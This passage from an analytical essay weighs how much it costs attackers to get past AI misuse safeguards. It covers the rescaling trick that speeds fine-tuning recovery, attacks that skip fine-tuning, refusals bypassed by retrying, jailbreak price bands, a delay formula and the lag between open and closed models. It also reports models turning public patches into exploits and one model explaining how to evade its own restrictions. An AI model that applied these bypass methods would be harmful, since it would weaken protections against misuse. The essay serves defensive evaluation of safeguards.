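A more fundamental objection is that the number of training steps depends on how the developer wrote the model down. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by a and then by b, and someone might want to train it to return the input unchanged. If a = 0, the model always outputs zero whether b is 1 or 0, so nobody could tell the two versions apart by testing them. A single training step can repair the version with b = 1 by setting a to 1, but the version with b = 0 never improves, because when both numbers are zero, a small change to either one alone makes no difference to the output.

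In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) use examples like this to prove that removing harmful information doesn't guarantee slow recovery. They then make a similar point with the actual models from *Deep Ignorance*. Some parameters in a large model can be scaled up and others down so that the changes cancel out. The model still gives the same answers, but fine-tuning changes it at a different speed. The rescaling takes little compute and needs no training or data.

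The team fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models for 293 steps, repeating each attack three times. The table shows the median number of steps to reach 60% accuracy on the training material and the average final accuracy.

| Model | Steps to 60% | Final accuracy, training material | Final accuracy, new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
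| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The last row shows the most serious problem with relying on step counts. By this measure, the slowed model looks more resistant than the filtered one, even though it has had no harmful material removed. A developer could raise a model's step count without making it any safer, because an attacker who understood the trick could easily reverse it.

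From these results, Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is "simply" an artifact of parameterisation, the choice of numbers used to write the model. I don't think the evidence supports this. Rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training material, which a model can partly memorise, but on new material it closed only about 9 of the 15 points. The remaining 6 points could be noise, since there were only three runs per model, or a real effect of the filtering.

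The comparison is also a little unfair, because the team had sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one. An attacker could try to speed up both, and the unfiltered model might then pull ahead again. The attack was only about 3% as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so we can't tell from it how the filtered model would have fared over 10,000 steps.

Elsewhere the paper is more cautious, limiting its conclusion to "these runs and budget" and accepting that filtering can still slow an attack. It does refute the idea that we can measure recovery on the model as released and treat the result as a minimum for every attacker. The evaluator has to look for the version of the model that recovers fastest. In another experiment, the team removed a small language model's ability to do a task, and rescaling cut recovery from 280 steps to 25, though they ran that comparison only once.

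Some of this problem is already familiar. In one of the smaller experiments, rescaling was mathematically the same as changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. An attacker who tries several learning rates would get the same benefit without knowing anything about parameterisation.

### Attacks that skip the fine-tuning

An attacker might not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, studied two defences designed to withstand fine-tuning. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training. SEAM trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its general abilities. They tried two simple, well-known attacks that involve no further training. Success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defence, the model and the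 set of harmful requests.

SEAM did much worse than TAR. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the more effective attack succeeded on 73% to 96% of requests against SEAM and 26% to 62% against TAR. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, but ten well-chosen variants were enough to reach, on average, 85% of the full success rate. The researchers trained the defended models themselves, and the original developers might have made stronger ones.

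The defences failed because they leave the harmful knowledge in the model. Fine-tuning attacks often only remove the model's tendency to refuse, and other methods can do that with fewer resources. The number of fine-tuning steps that TAR or SEAM can withstand therefore measures how hard it is to carry out an attack that a sensible attacker wouldn't choose.

Filtering should hold up better against these attacks, since a filtered model contains little for them to recover, but it doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well even though they had never learned the answers. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either one. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined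 with supplied text.

It isn't clear how much this weakness matters in practice. An attacker who already has the right documents could read them, so the model might not add much, though it could help an attacker who can't understand them. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject can use documents about it as well as a model that has that knowledge.

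Testing more attacks gives a better estimate of the smallest budget an attacker needs. Hossain and colleagues tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. For every model, at least one attack produced highly harmful answers while leaving general ability mostly intact. Under its most harmful attack, each model scored above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. This is strong evidence against defences that rely on refusal, but the team didn't focus on models with filtered training data.

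### Multiples of computing power

Some researchers express a safeguard's strength as a multiple of computing power rather than in steps. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, and used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities.

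The 7,000 figure means that the largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It measures the effect of filtering at the end of training. It is easy to misread as the cost of an attack, which depends on how much work it takes to teach the model medicine afterwards.

Rathi and Radford measured that too, by fine-tuning each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training. The model trained with filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned model, and the one trained with filtered tokens needed 13 times as many. Filtering tokens was therefore about nine times as effective as filtering documents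 by the measure that matters to an attacker, compared with over 200 times by the first measure, on which filtering documents gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold.

The advantage of 1.5 to 1 for filtering documents is also much smaller than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The results don't contradict each other, because the two studies differ in the subject filtered, the size of the models, the safeguard used for comparison and the test for recovery. But they are a reason not to assume that filtering is generally "ten times more resistant".

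The study is one of the few to measure how resistance changes with model size. Across models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of the computing power used to train them. This share fell with size for both filtering and unlearning, but it fell faster for unlearning, so filtering's advantage grew.

Undoing a safeguard can take more computing power on a larger model even if it takes a smaller share of the amount used in training. Suppose one model took 100 times as much computing power to train as another, and undoing its safeguard takes 0.1% of its training compute, compared with 1% for the smaller model (again, invented numbers). Undoing the safeguard would still take ten times as much computing power on the larger model.

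If the number of steps stays the same and the cost of each step grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the *Deep Ignorance* attack would cost roughly $700 to $2,000 on a model with 70 billion parameters and $10,000 to $30,000 on one with a trillion. The assumption about steps is shaky, because larger models tend to learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might pick up a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from documents that the user supplies. Their largest model was hundreds of times smaller than one with a trillion parameters, so it would be unwise to rely on the trend at that size.

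The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, while the original training used 550 billion, about 1,800 times as many. Safeguards could therefore become much harder to undo before an attacker would do better to train a model from scratch, although training from scratch is getting cheaper.

### What the step count leaves out

The biggest omitted cost might be the data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models using documents that other researchers had already collected. The makers of the WMDP datasets and tests reported spending more than $200,000 on them, around a thousand times the rental cost of the attack. O'Brien's team suggest that a good collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help, and that truly dangerous material could be even harder to get.

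If this is right, the need for data could hinder attackers much more than the need for computing power, but nobody knows how good the data has to be. The $200,000 also paid for writing the test questions, which an attacker could do without, and once one person has assembled the collection, many others can copy it. The failure of circuit breaking under harmless fine-tuning suggests that attackers may not need such data at all when a safeguard only suppresses knowledge.

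The count also leaves out skill. Someone has to prepare the data, set up the training and notice when it goes wrong. This might deter a person who has never trained a model, but it takes roughly the same skill for 500 steps as for 10,000, so a safeguard that withstands more steps doesn't take much more skill to remove. Most would-be misusers don't need the skill themselves, because altered models spread.

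The usual figures also cover only the run that worked. An attacker doesn't know the best settings in advance, and Hossain and colleagues allowed 40 trials for each attack on each model to find them. If each full-length run cost $70 to $200, as the *Deep Ignorance* attack did, 40 runs would cost about $2,800 to $8,000. A careful attacker would pay less, because short runs can rule out most of the bad settings. Still, the cost compared with an attacker's budget should include failed runs, just as the cost of a jailbreak has to include failed candidates.

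Finally, the attacker has to check whether the ability is back. Fine-tuning that removes safeguards can also damage the model. Hossain and colleagues therefore accepted an attack only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%. Without this limit, some models looked very harmful because they no longer refused anything, but may have been too damaged to be useful in practice.

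Even a model that passes such a test might give wrong answers on the dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, one kind of tampering raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the version without visible choices, and the team suspected that the models had only got better at guessing. An expert could check a model by asking it questions and judging the answers, but a novice can't judge them and might have to try the instructions in a laboratory, which costs far more than $200.

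## From cost to delay for attackers with different budgets

A safeguard can delay an attacker in two ways. Bypassing it takes working time, such as the 7 hours that AISI's experts spent on one model's biological safeguards. An attacker who can't afford the bypass also has to wait until it gets cheaper, which could take years.

With enough money, an attacker can avoid the wait entirely but can only shorten the work. A rich attacker can rent more graphics cards or hire a second specialist to finish sooner, while a hobbyist who can't pay the specialist may wait a decade for 7 hours of work.

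### Calculating the wait

Suppose a bypass costs C today, and the cost falls by a factor of r every year. After t years it costs C / r^t. An attacker with a fixed budget B can afford it once C / r^t has fallen to B, which happens when r^t = C / B. Taking logarithms gives:

delay = ln(C / B) / ln(r)

An attacker whose budget is at least C can go ahead today, so their delay is zero.

The formula needs a value for r. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar buys on AI graphics cards has doubled about every two years, or grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of 2.83 a year. Rounding that to 3 and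 multiplying by 1.4 gives a combined rate of 4.2.

Actual prices have fallen at a similar pace. In Pilz and colleagues' examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a factor of 3.2 a year.

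The table gives the wait in years for two invented barriers.

| Attacker's budget | $100,000 barrier, r = 1.4 | $100,000 barrier, r = 4.2 | $1 million barrier, r = 1.4 | $1 million barrier, r = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 13.7 | 3.2 | 20.5 | 4.8 |
| $10,000 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| $100,000 | 0 | 0 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| $1 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Making the barrier ten times as expensive to bypass adds 6.8 years at the slower rate and 1.6 at the faster one, for both the attacker with $1,000 and the one with $10,000. The delay is the same because multiplying C by ten adds ln(10) to the numerator, whatever the budget. The added delay is shorter for an attacker with $200,000, who could already afford the cheaper bypass. Their wait goes from nothing to 4.8 years at the slower rate or 1.1 at the faster one.

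The delay grows only with the logarithm of the cost, so at r = 1.4 developers must raise the cost tenfold for each further 6.8 years. For the same reason, errors in C have a fairly small effect on the delay. If a red team's cost estimate is off by a factor of two, the delay changes by about two years at r = 1.4 and by about six months at r = 4.2. An error in r matters more, as the difference between the columns shows.

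The formula treats the budget as fixed, but attackers can save. If an attacker has $10,000 today and saves another $10,000 a year, then at r = 1.4 their savings will match the falling cost of the $100,000 bypass in a little under three years instead of 6.8 years.

A developer who wants to hold off an attacker with budget B for T years needs a safeguard that costs B × r^T to bypass today. For a $10,000 budget and a three-year delay, that is about $27,000 at r = 1.4 and about $740,000 at r = 4.2. The larger figure is more than 3,000 times the cost of running the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

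### Which costs fall, and how fast

The rate of 4.2 is for training a new model, but someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model is altering an existing one. That model's architecture and parameter count are fixed, so each token of fine-tuning will take about the same number of operations next year as it does today. This attacker benefits from cheaper hardware but not obviously from more efficient training, so 1.4 seems closer to the right rate for them.

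Attack methods tend to improve in jumps. In one small test, Rosati and colleagues' rescaling trick made recovery about 11 times faster. Hardware improving by a factor of 1.4 a year would take about seven years to save an attacker as much. A smooth curve will therefore look too pessimistic until somebody publishes a trick like this, and too optimistic afterwards.

Neither rate fits a hosted model well, because the developer sets the price of each attempt and can patch the weaknesses that attackers find. If the developer patches weaknesses faster than attackers find new ones, the cost of a bypass rises over time, and an attacker who can't afford it today will never be able to. If someone posts a working jailbreak online, the cost drops to almost nothing until the developer blocks that jailbreak.

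For retraining, newer estimates shorten the waits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that hardware improves about 1.5 times a year and cites an estimate of about 6 times a year for algorithms, which multiply to r = 9. At that rate, the $100,000 barrier holds off a $1,000 attacker for 2.1 years and a $10,000 attacker for about one year. Holding off the $10,000 attacker for three years would require a $7.3 million barrier.

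That is probably the high end. The same paper's "conservative" estimate is that effective computing power grows tenfold a year, but this includes the industry's spending on hardware, which grows 2.5 times a year and doesn't help an attacker with a fixed budget. Dividing out both the spending growth and the improvement in hardware leaves about 2.7 times a year for algorithms, close to the older estimate of 2.83.

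Even the older estimate may not apply to small attackers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured progress came from training at ever larger scales, where the newer methods help most, and not simply from the passage of time. If so, costs would fall more slowly than the estimate implies for someone retraining a small model on a small budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for models that did more with the same amount of training. Its estimates of the yearly gain in capability range from 0.1 to 1.6 units, with a median of about 0.4. Because the largest is sixteen times the smallest, these waits are too uncertain to quote to the nearest month.

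Computing is also only part of the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the $100,000 barrier consists of $20,000 of computing and $80,000 in wages for a specialist. Cheaper hardware alone would never bring this within reach of an attacker with $10,000, because the wages are eight times their budget. If an AI agent could do the specialist's job for $2,000, the total would drop to $22,000. If that total then fell by a factor of 1.4 each year, the attacker could afford it after 2.3 years.

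A similar change has already happened in software security. When a company publishes a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Anthropic says a shortage of experts has historically limited this work, and reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model built working attacks on its own from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Breaking an AI model's safeguards is a different task, but it draws on similar skills. Axios reports in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers have got GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to explain how to get around its own restrictions.

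### Other ways to get the same help

So far we have assumed that the attacker must get past one particular safeguard. In practice, attackers want the help that the safeguard blocks, and they will take the cheapest way to get it. The delay is therefore the shortest wait among all the routes open to them.

The most obvious route is to switch to a different model. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker who meets a refusal will probably try several models, so everyone's security depends heavily on the least secure ones within reach. Someone who can get what they need from Grok 4.5 for $58 has no reason to spend $14,000 on GPT-5.6 Sol. This holds only if the less secure model is capable enough for the task, which the price of a jailbreak doesn't measure.

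Attackers can also train a model without safeguards. This may be much more expensive at first than removing safeguards from an existing model, but its cost falls faster. Suppose that removing the safeguards costs $100,000 today and falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, while training an equivalent model without them costs $1 million and falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. Training becomes cheaper after 2.1 years, when both cost about $49,000. An attacker with $10,000 would have to wait 6.8 years to remove the safeguards, but only 3.2 years to train the equivalent model.

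This limits how long any safeguard on a small open-weight model can delay an attacker. Repeating the full training run in *Deep Ignorance* at the attack's price per token would cost about 1,800 times as much as the attack, or roughly $126,000 to $360,000. With r = 4.2, an attacker with $10,000 could afford that in 1.8 to 2.5 years, so even a perfect safeguard on a model of that size would delay them by less than three years. The estimate is generous to the attacker, who would also need hundreds of billions of tokens of text and the skill to manage a long training run. Pilz and colleagues warn that computing power alone doesn't guarantee a capable model.

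An attacker might also hire a person. If a willing chemist charges $50,000 (again an invented figure), then a group that wants a chemist's help will never pay more than that to break a safeguard, and a group that already has $50,000 doesn't have to wait. Finding the chemist is risky, though, because the chemist might go to the police.

Finally, the attacker may not need a leading model. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that internet searches and unguarded open-weight models were enough to solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests. When attackers can get the help they need from these sources, a safeguard on a leading model doesn't delay them, however much it costs to bypass.

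### A few months behind

The most important alternative at present is an open-weight model about as good as the hosted one. The research group Epoch AI compares open-weight and closed models using an index that combines many capability tests. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

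The gap used to be wider. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. But the gap has widened slightly since October 2025, when it averaged around three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyberattack capability. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

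The headline range seems to understate how far DeepSeek's model lags behind the best closed models. On the simulated network, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model of its time. AISI regards the network tests as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. But the network tests may be more relevant, because an attacker who wants to break into a company has to carry out the whole attack.

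The safeguards on these models barely hindered AISI. DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Every non-zero wait in the table above is longer than a year and a half. If an equally capable model without effective safeguards arrives in four to seven months, all of these waits shrink to that length. The $1,000 attacker who faced a 13.7-year wait then waits no longer than the one who faced 1.6 years.

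The lag also limits how much cost is worth adding. At r = 4.2, a bypass has to cost only about $16,000 today to delay an attacker with $10,000 by four months, and about $23,000 to delay them by seven. Raising the cost from $23,000 to $100,000 adds no further delay for that attacker, because after seven months they can download another model. The extra cost still helps against richer attackers, who could otherwise pay for the bypass immediately.

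The lag is a poor guide to how long the next jump in ability will take to copy, because it compares today's open-weight models with closed models from a few months ago. AISI makes this point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models, as The Decoder reported. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

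The test setup also affects the results. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, criticizes the usual comparisons for running every model in the same simple setup rather than in the coding tools that developers train their models to use. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The lag in cyber ability is also weak evidence of the lag in biology. A developer could filter dangerous biology out of the training data and still release a model that writes excellent code, and the general index would then understate the biological gap. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its results.

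An attacker also has to run the model somewhere. The largest open-weight models need rented servers, where the cloud company might notice the misuse. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. An attacker who works only at home may therefore have to wait several months longer than one who rents servers.

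Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the lag by delaying their own releases. Z.ai published the parameters of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is a small but noticeable addition to a lag of a few months, and the delay cost far less than a research programme on tamper resistance would.

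### Delay is useful only if somebody uses it

Physical security designers count only the delay that comes after detection. Suppose a burglar needs 20 minutes to get through a fence and 10 minutes to open a vault, and guards arrive 12 minutes after an alarm (invented numbers). If the alarm is on the fence, the guards arrive with 18 minutes to spare. If it is on the vault door, they arrive two minutes after the burglar has left, and even a fence twice as strong would not change that.

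The time an attacker needs to find a jailbreak also matters only relative to how quickly the developer responds. FAR.AI describes the search for a vulnerable model as a race in which the attacker may give up, find a way through, or "make enough noise" for security staff to catch them. If a developer's monitors flag an account in the first hour and staff ban it in the second, a safeguard that takes 7 hours to break is strong enough against that account. But if staff review flags only once a week, that safeguard is no better than one that takes 10 minutes to break.

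Nobody is alerted when an attacker fine-tunes a model on their own computer. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once good models run on local hardware, the chance to detect their misuse for weapons of mass destruction is gone. Making the attack on an open-weight model take 34 hours instead of 17 therefore only doubles what the attacker pays for graphics cards, without giving anyone a better chance to step in.

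The longer wait, before an attacker can afford a capability, does come with some warning. The most expensive models usually gain a dangerous ability first, so testers can find it there while most attackers still can't afford it. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between the warning and the spread of the ability an "adaptation buffer". Like the delay formula, her argument starts from falling costs. Ever smaller actors can reach a fixed level of ability, so restricting access to it becomes harder every year. She therefore thinks governments should treat restrictions as a way to gain time and not as a permanent solution.

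Toner proposes lengthening the buffer at both ends. Keeping the best models closed for a while delays the date when everybody has the ability, and better forecasting lets defenders know earlier what is coming. A test that gives six months' more warning could be worth as much as a safeguard that lasts six months longer, and might be much cheaper.

What defenders should do in that time is the subject of work by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability while taking as given that it exists and has spread. Their framework follows the path from the use of a model, through an initial harm, to the wider impact, and society can step in before each stage:

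- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier, for example by keeping key materials from attackers or threatening credible punishment.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by finding and repairing security flaws before an attacker uses them.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example with backup power for hospitals and practised plans for restarting an electricity grid.

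Bernardi and colleagues want society to go through a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. They recommend that companies release their most advanced models in stages to leave time for this, and that governments encourage the defensive use of those models while most attackers have only weaker ones. A safeguard therefore needs to hold only until the cycle is complete.

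The best evidence that defenders can use a short lead comes from Mozilla. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, that Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, and that it shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After gaining access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. At that rate, a four-month lag is enough time to fix many bugs.

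A repair protects people only once they have installed it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help attackers before it protects users. Defenders need the delay to last until the update has gone out, so distributing updates faster may help them more than another few months of safeguards.

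Firefox is also an unusually easy case, because one organisation controls the code and can send an update to every user. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who points out that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. But the same article reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, so the model that ends the delay for attackers can also help defenders who lack access to the best closed models.

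In biology, many defences take far longer. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, so even giving defenders a better model might not be enough. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after the harm became widely understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested.

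A four-month delay is therefore worth much more to some defenders than to others. A browser maker can ship several updates in that time. A hospital that needs two years to replace its computers gets little from four months and not much more from eight, unless it started early. To value a safeguard's delay, an evaluator has to know how long the defenders need, and hardly anybody measures that. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) is an early attempt to identify indicators of how well a society can cope with shocks from AI.

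## Budget tiers already in use

A safeguard that costs $100,000 to bypass may hold off an attacker with $1,000 for years, but it doesn't delay an attacker with $100,000. Anyone who judges safeguards by this cost therefore has to decide which attackers the safeguards should stop and how much money those attackers have. Cryptographers and computer security specialists had to decide this before AI developers did, and some people working on AI have borrowed their answers.

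### What it costs to find a cipher key

In the mid-1990s, the US government generally let companies export mass-market encryption software only if it used 40-bit keys. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) worked out who could afford to break keys of that length, and how long keys would have to be to keep out richer attackers.

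If a cipher has no weaknesses, an attacker has to try keys one by one, and on average finds the right one after trying half of them. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. The team priced this search using the chips of the time. A programmable chip costing $200 could test 30 million keys a second. A custom chip costing $10 could test 200 million, but only a large buyer could afford to have one designed.

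The table gives the average search time for 40-bit keys and for the 56-bit keys of DES, which was the US government's standard cipher at the time. The last three rows assume custom chips.

| Attacker | Budget | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Key length needed in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hacker, borrowed computer time | almost nothing | 1 week | infeasible | 45 bits |
| Lone hacker | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
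| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

At 75 bits, the intelligence agency would need about 70 days and $19 million to break each key. But the team wanted encrypted data to stay secret for 20 years, and they assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 18 months, or about 13 times over that period. Each extra bit offsets one doubling, so they added 14 bits and recommended keys of at least 90 bits. The same calculation applies to a safeguard that has to withstand a given budget for a given number of years.

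The search times are calculated from chip prices with simple arithmetic, but much less evidence supports the budgets. The bottom tier has some support, since two French students had recently found a 40-bit key in a few days using idle computers at their school. For the top tier, Blaze and colleagues point out that $300 million is less than the United States spent on the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to salvage a single Russian submarine. That is a good reason to think an intelligence agency could afford the machine. They admit the expense might be hard to justify for one target, but think it makes sense against a cipher that everybody uses. The same reasoning applies to universal jailbreaks, which are also reusable.

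A later paper on the same problem, *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, does not use attacker budgets, arguing that an organisation can rarely identify its attackers and that it is even harder to judge how powerful they are. The paper instead assumes that DES was secure enough for commercial use until 1982, five years after its introduction, and projects that margin of safety into the future. An AI developer would struggle to do the same, because there is no earlier safeguard that everyone agrees was good enough.

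### Points instead of dollars

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, has no budgets in money. Evaluators instead work out the "attack potential" that someone would need to break the product. Version 3.1 of the evaluation manual has them add up points for five factors:

- Time runs from 0 points for up to a day to 19 for more than six months.
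- Expertise scores 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient attacker, 6 for an expert and 8 for several experts in different fields.
- Knowledge of the product runs from 0 for public information to 11 for the developer's most closely held secrets.
- Access runs from 0 if the attacker can get at the product freely to 10 if access is difficult.
- Equipment runs from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of custom-built ones.

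An attack that scores below 10 needs only "basic" attack potential, and one that scores 20 to 24 needs "high" potential. A product can be certified as resistant to attackers with high potential only if no workable attack on it scores below 25.

Scoring the factors separately shows what kind of attacker the evaluator has in mind, but adding up the scores hides this. An attack that takes an expert a month scores 10 points, the same as one that takes a layman three months. Certifiers set the points by agreement, and nobody can convert them into dollars.

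The scale is also too coarse for current AI safeguards. AISI's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and about 7 hours for a later one. If the experts used only public knowledge, ordinary access and standard equipment, both attacks score 6 points despite the roughly 40-fold difference in time, because each took an expert no more than a working day. Neither model would earn even the lowest rating.

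The certifiers' supplement for smart cards gives separate scores for finding a weakness and for using it. This refinement would suit jailbreaks well, because a single score can't describe both a specialist who may need hours to find a universal jailbreak and somebody else who can then use it in minutes.

### Stealing a model

The best-known tiers in AI security are for the theft of a model's weights, which are its learned parameters. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how developers could prevent this theft and sorted attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5.

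| Category | People | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1 | several days | up to $1,000 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1 | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | several months | up to $1 million |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | a year | up to $10 million |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion |

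The definitions also cover skill, equipment and access. The OC2 attacker, for example, is broadly capable in information security and has their own hacking infrastructure, but has no existing access to the organisation. The names are only examples of who might fit, and the definition takes precedence where the two disagree.

RAND developed the categories with experts' advice and describes them as thresholds along a continuum. It interviewed 32 experts for the whole report and asked them how likely each category was to succeed with each of 38 ways of stealing weights. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state categories. Their ratings are evidence about what an attacker with a given budget can do, but not about whether a crime syndicate would spend $1 million, because that figure is part of the category's definition.

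The report also warns against putting a dollar figure on attacks by states. A flaw that lets an attacker take over the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can use it again for far less. FAR.AI's figure of $58 for Grok 4.5 has the same problem because it leaves out the cost of building the toolkit.

### A novice with $30,000

Clymer and colleagues designed their tiers for misuse. In their example safety case, a novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. They define a misuse attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

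The two weeks matter more to the method than the $30,000. Both the effort needed to evade the safeguards and the attacker's willingness to continue are measured in time, so money doesn't enter the main calculation. The $30,000 mainly helps define who counts as a novice. It would also matter to one of the hypothetical developer's safeguards, which is to buy up jailbreaks on black markets when their price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay.

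The paper gives no evidence for its definition about how much money lone attackers have had, and it only sketches a method, so both figures are best read as placeholders. The safety case also assumes that the model can cause this kind of harm only by helping novices. To cover better-funded attackers, a developer who copied the argument would have to show separately that those attackers gain little from the model.

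### FAR.AI's bands

FAR.AI grades safeguards on its AI Security Leaderboard by how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues call a safeguard weak if the cost is less than $500, moderate if it is from $500 to $5,000, and strong if it is above $5,000.

They don't link these limits to any kind of attacker. In the announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI asks whether the price is high enough to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, but answering that would require an estimate of what those attackers can spend. Timm and colleagues call the right level of robustness "a complex question" and set a minimum instead. Their Minimal Standard requires a model to withstand readily available attacks that other developers' defences already stop. This is a sensible way to find developers who have fallen behind their competitors, but it can't establish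 whether a terrorist group could afford to break the best model.

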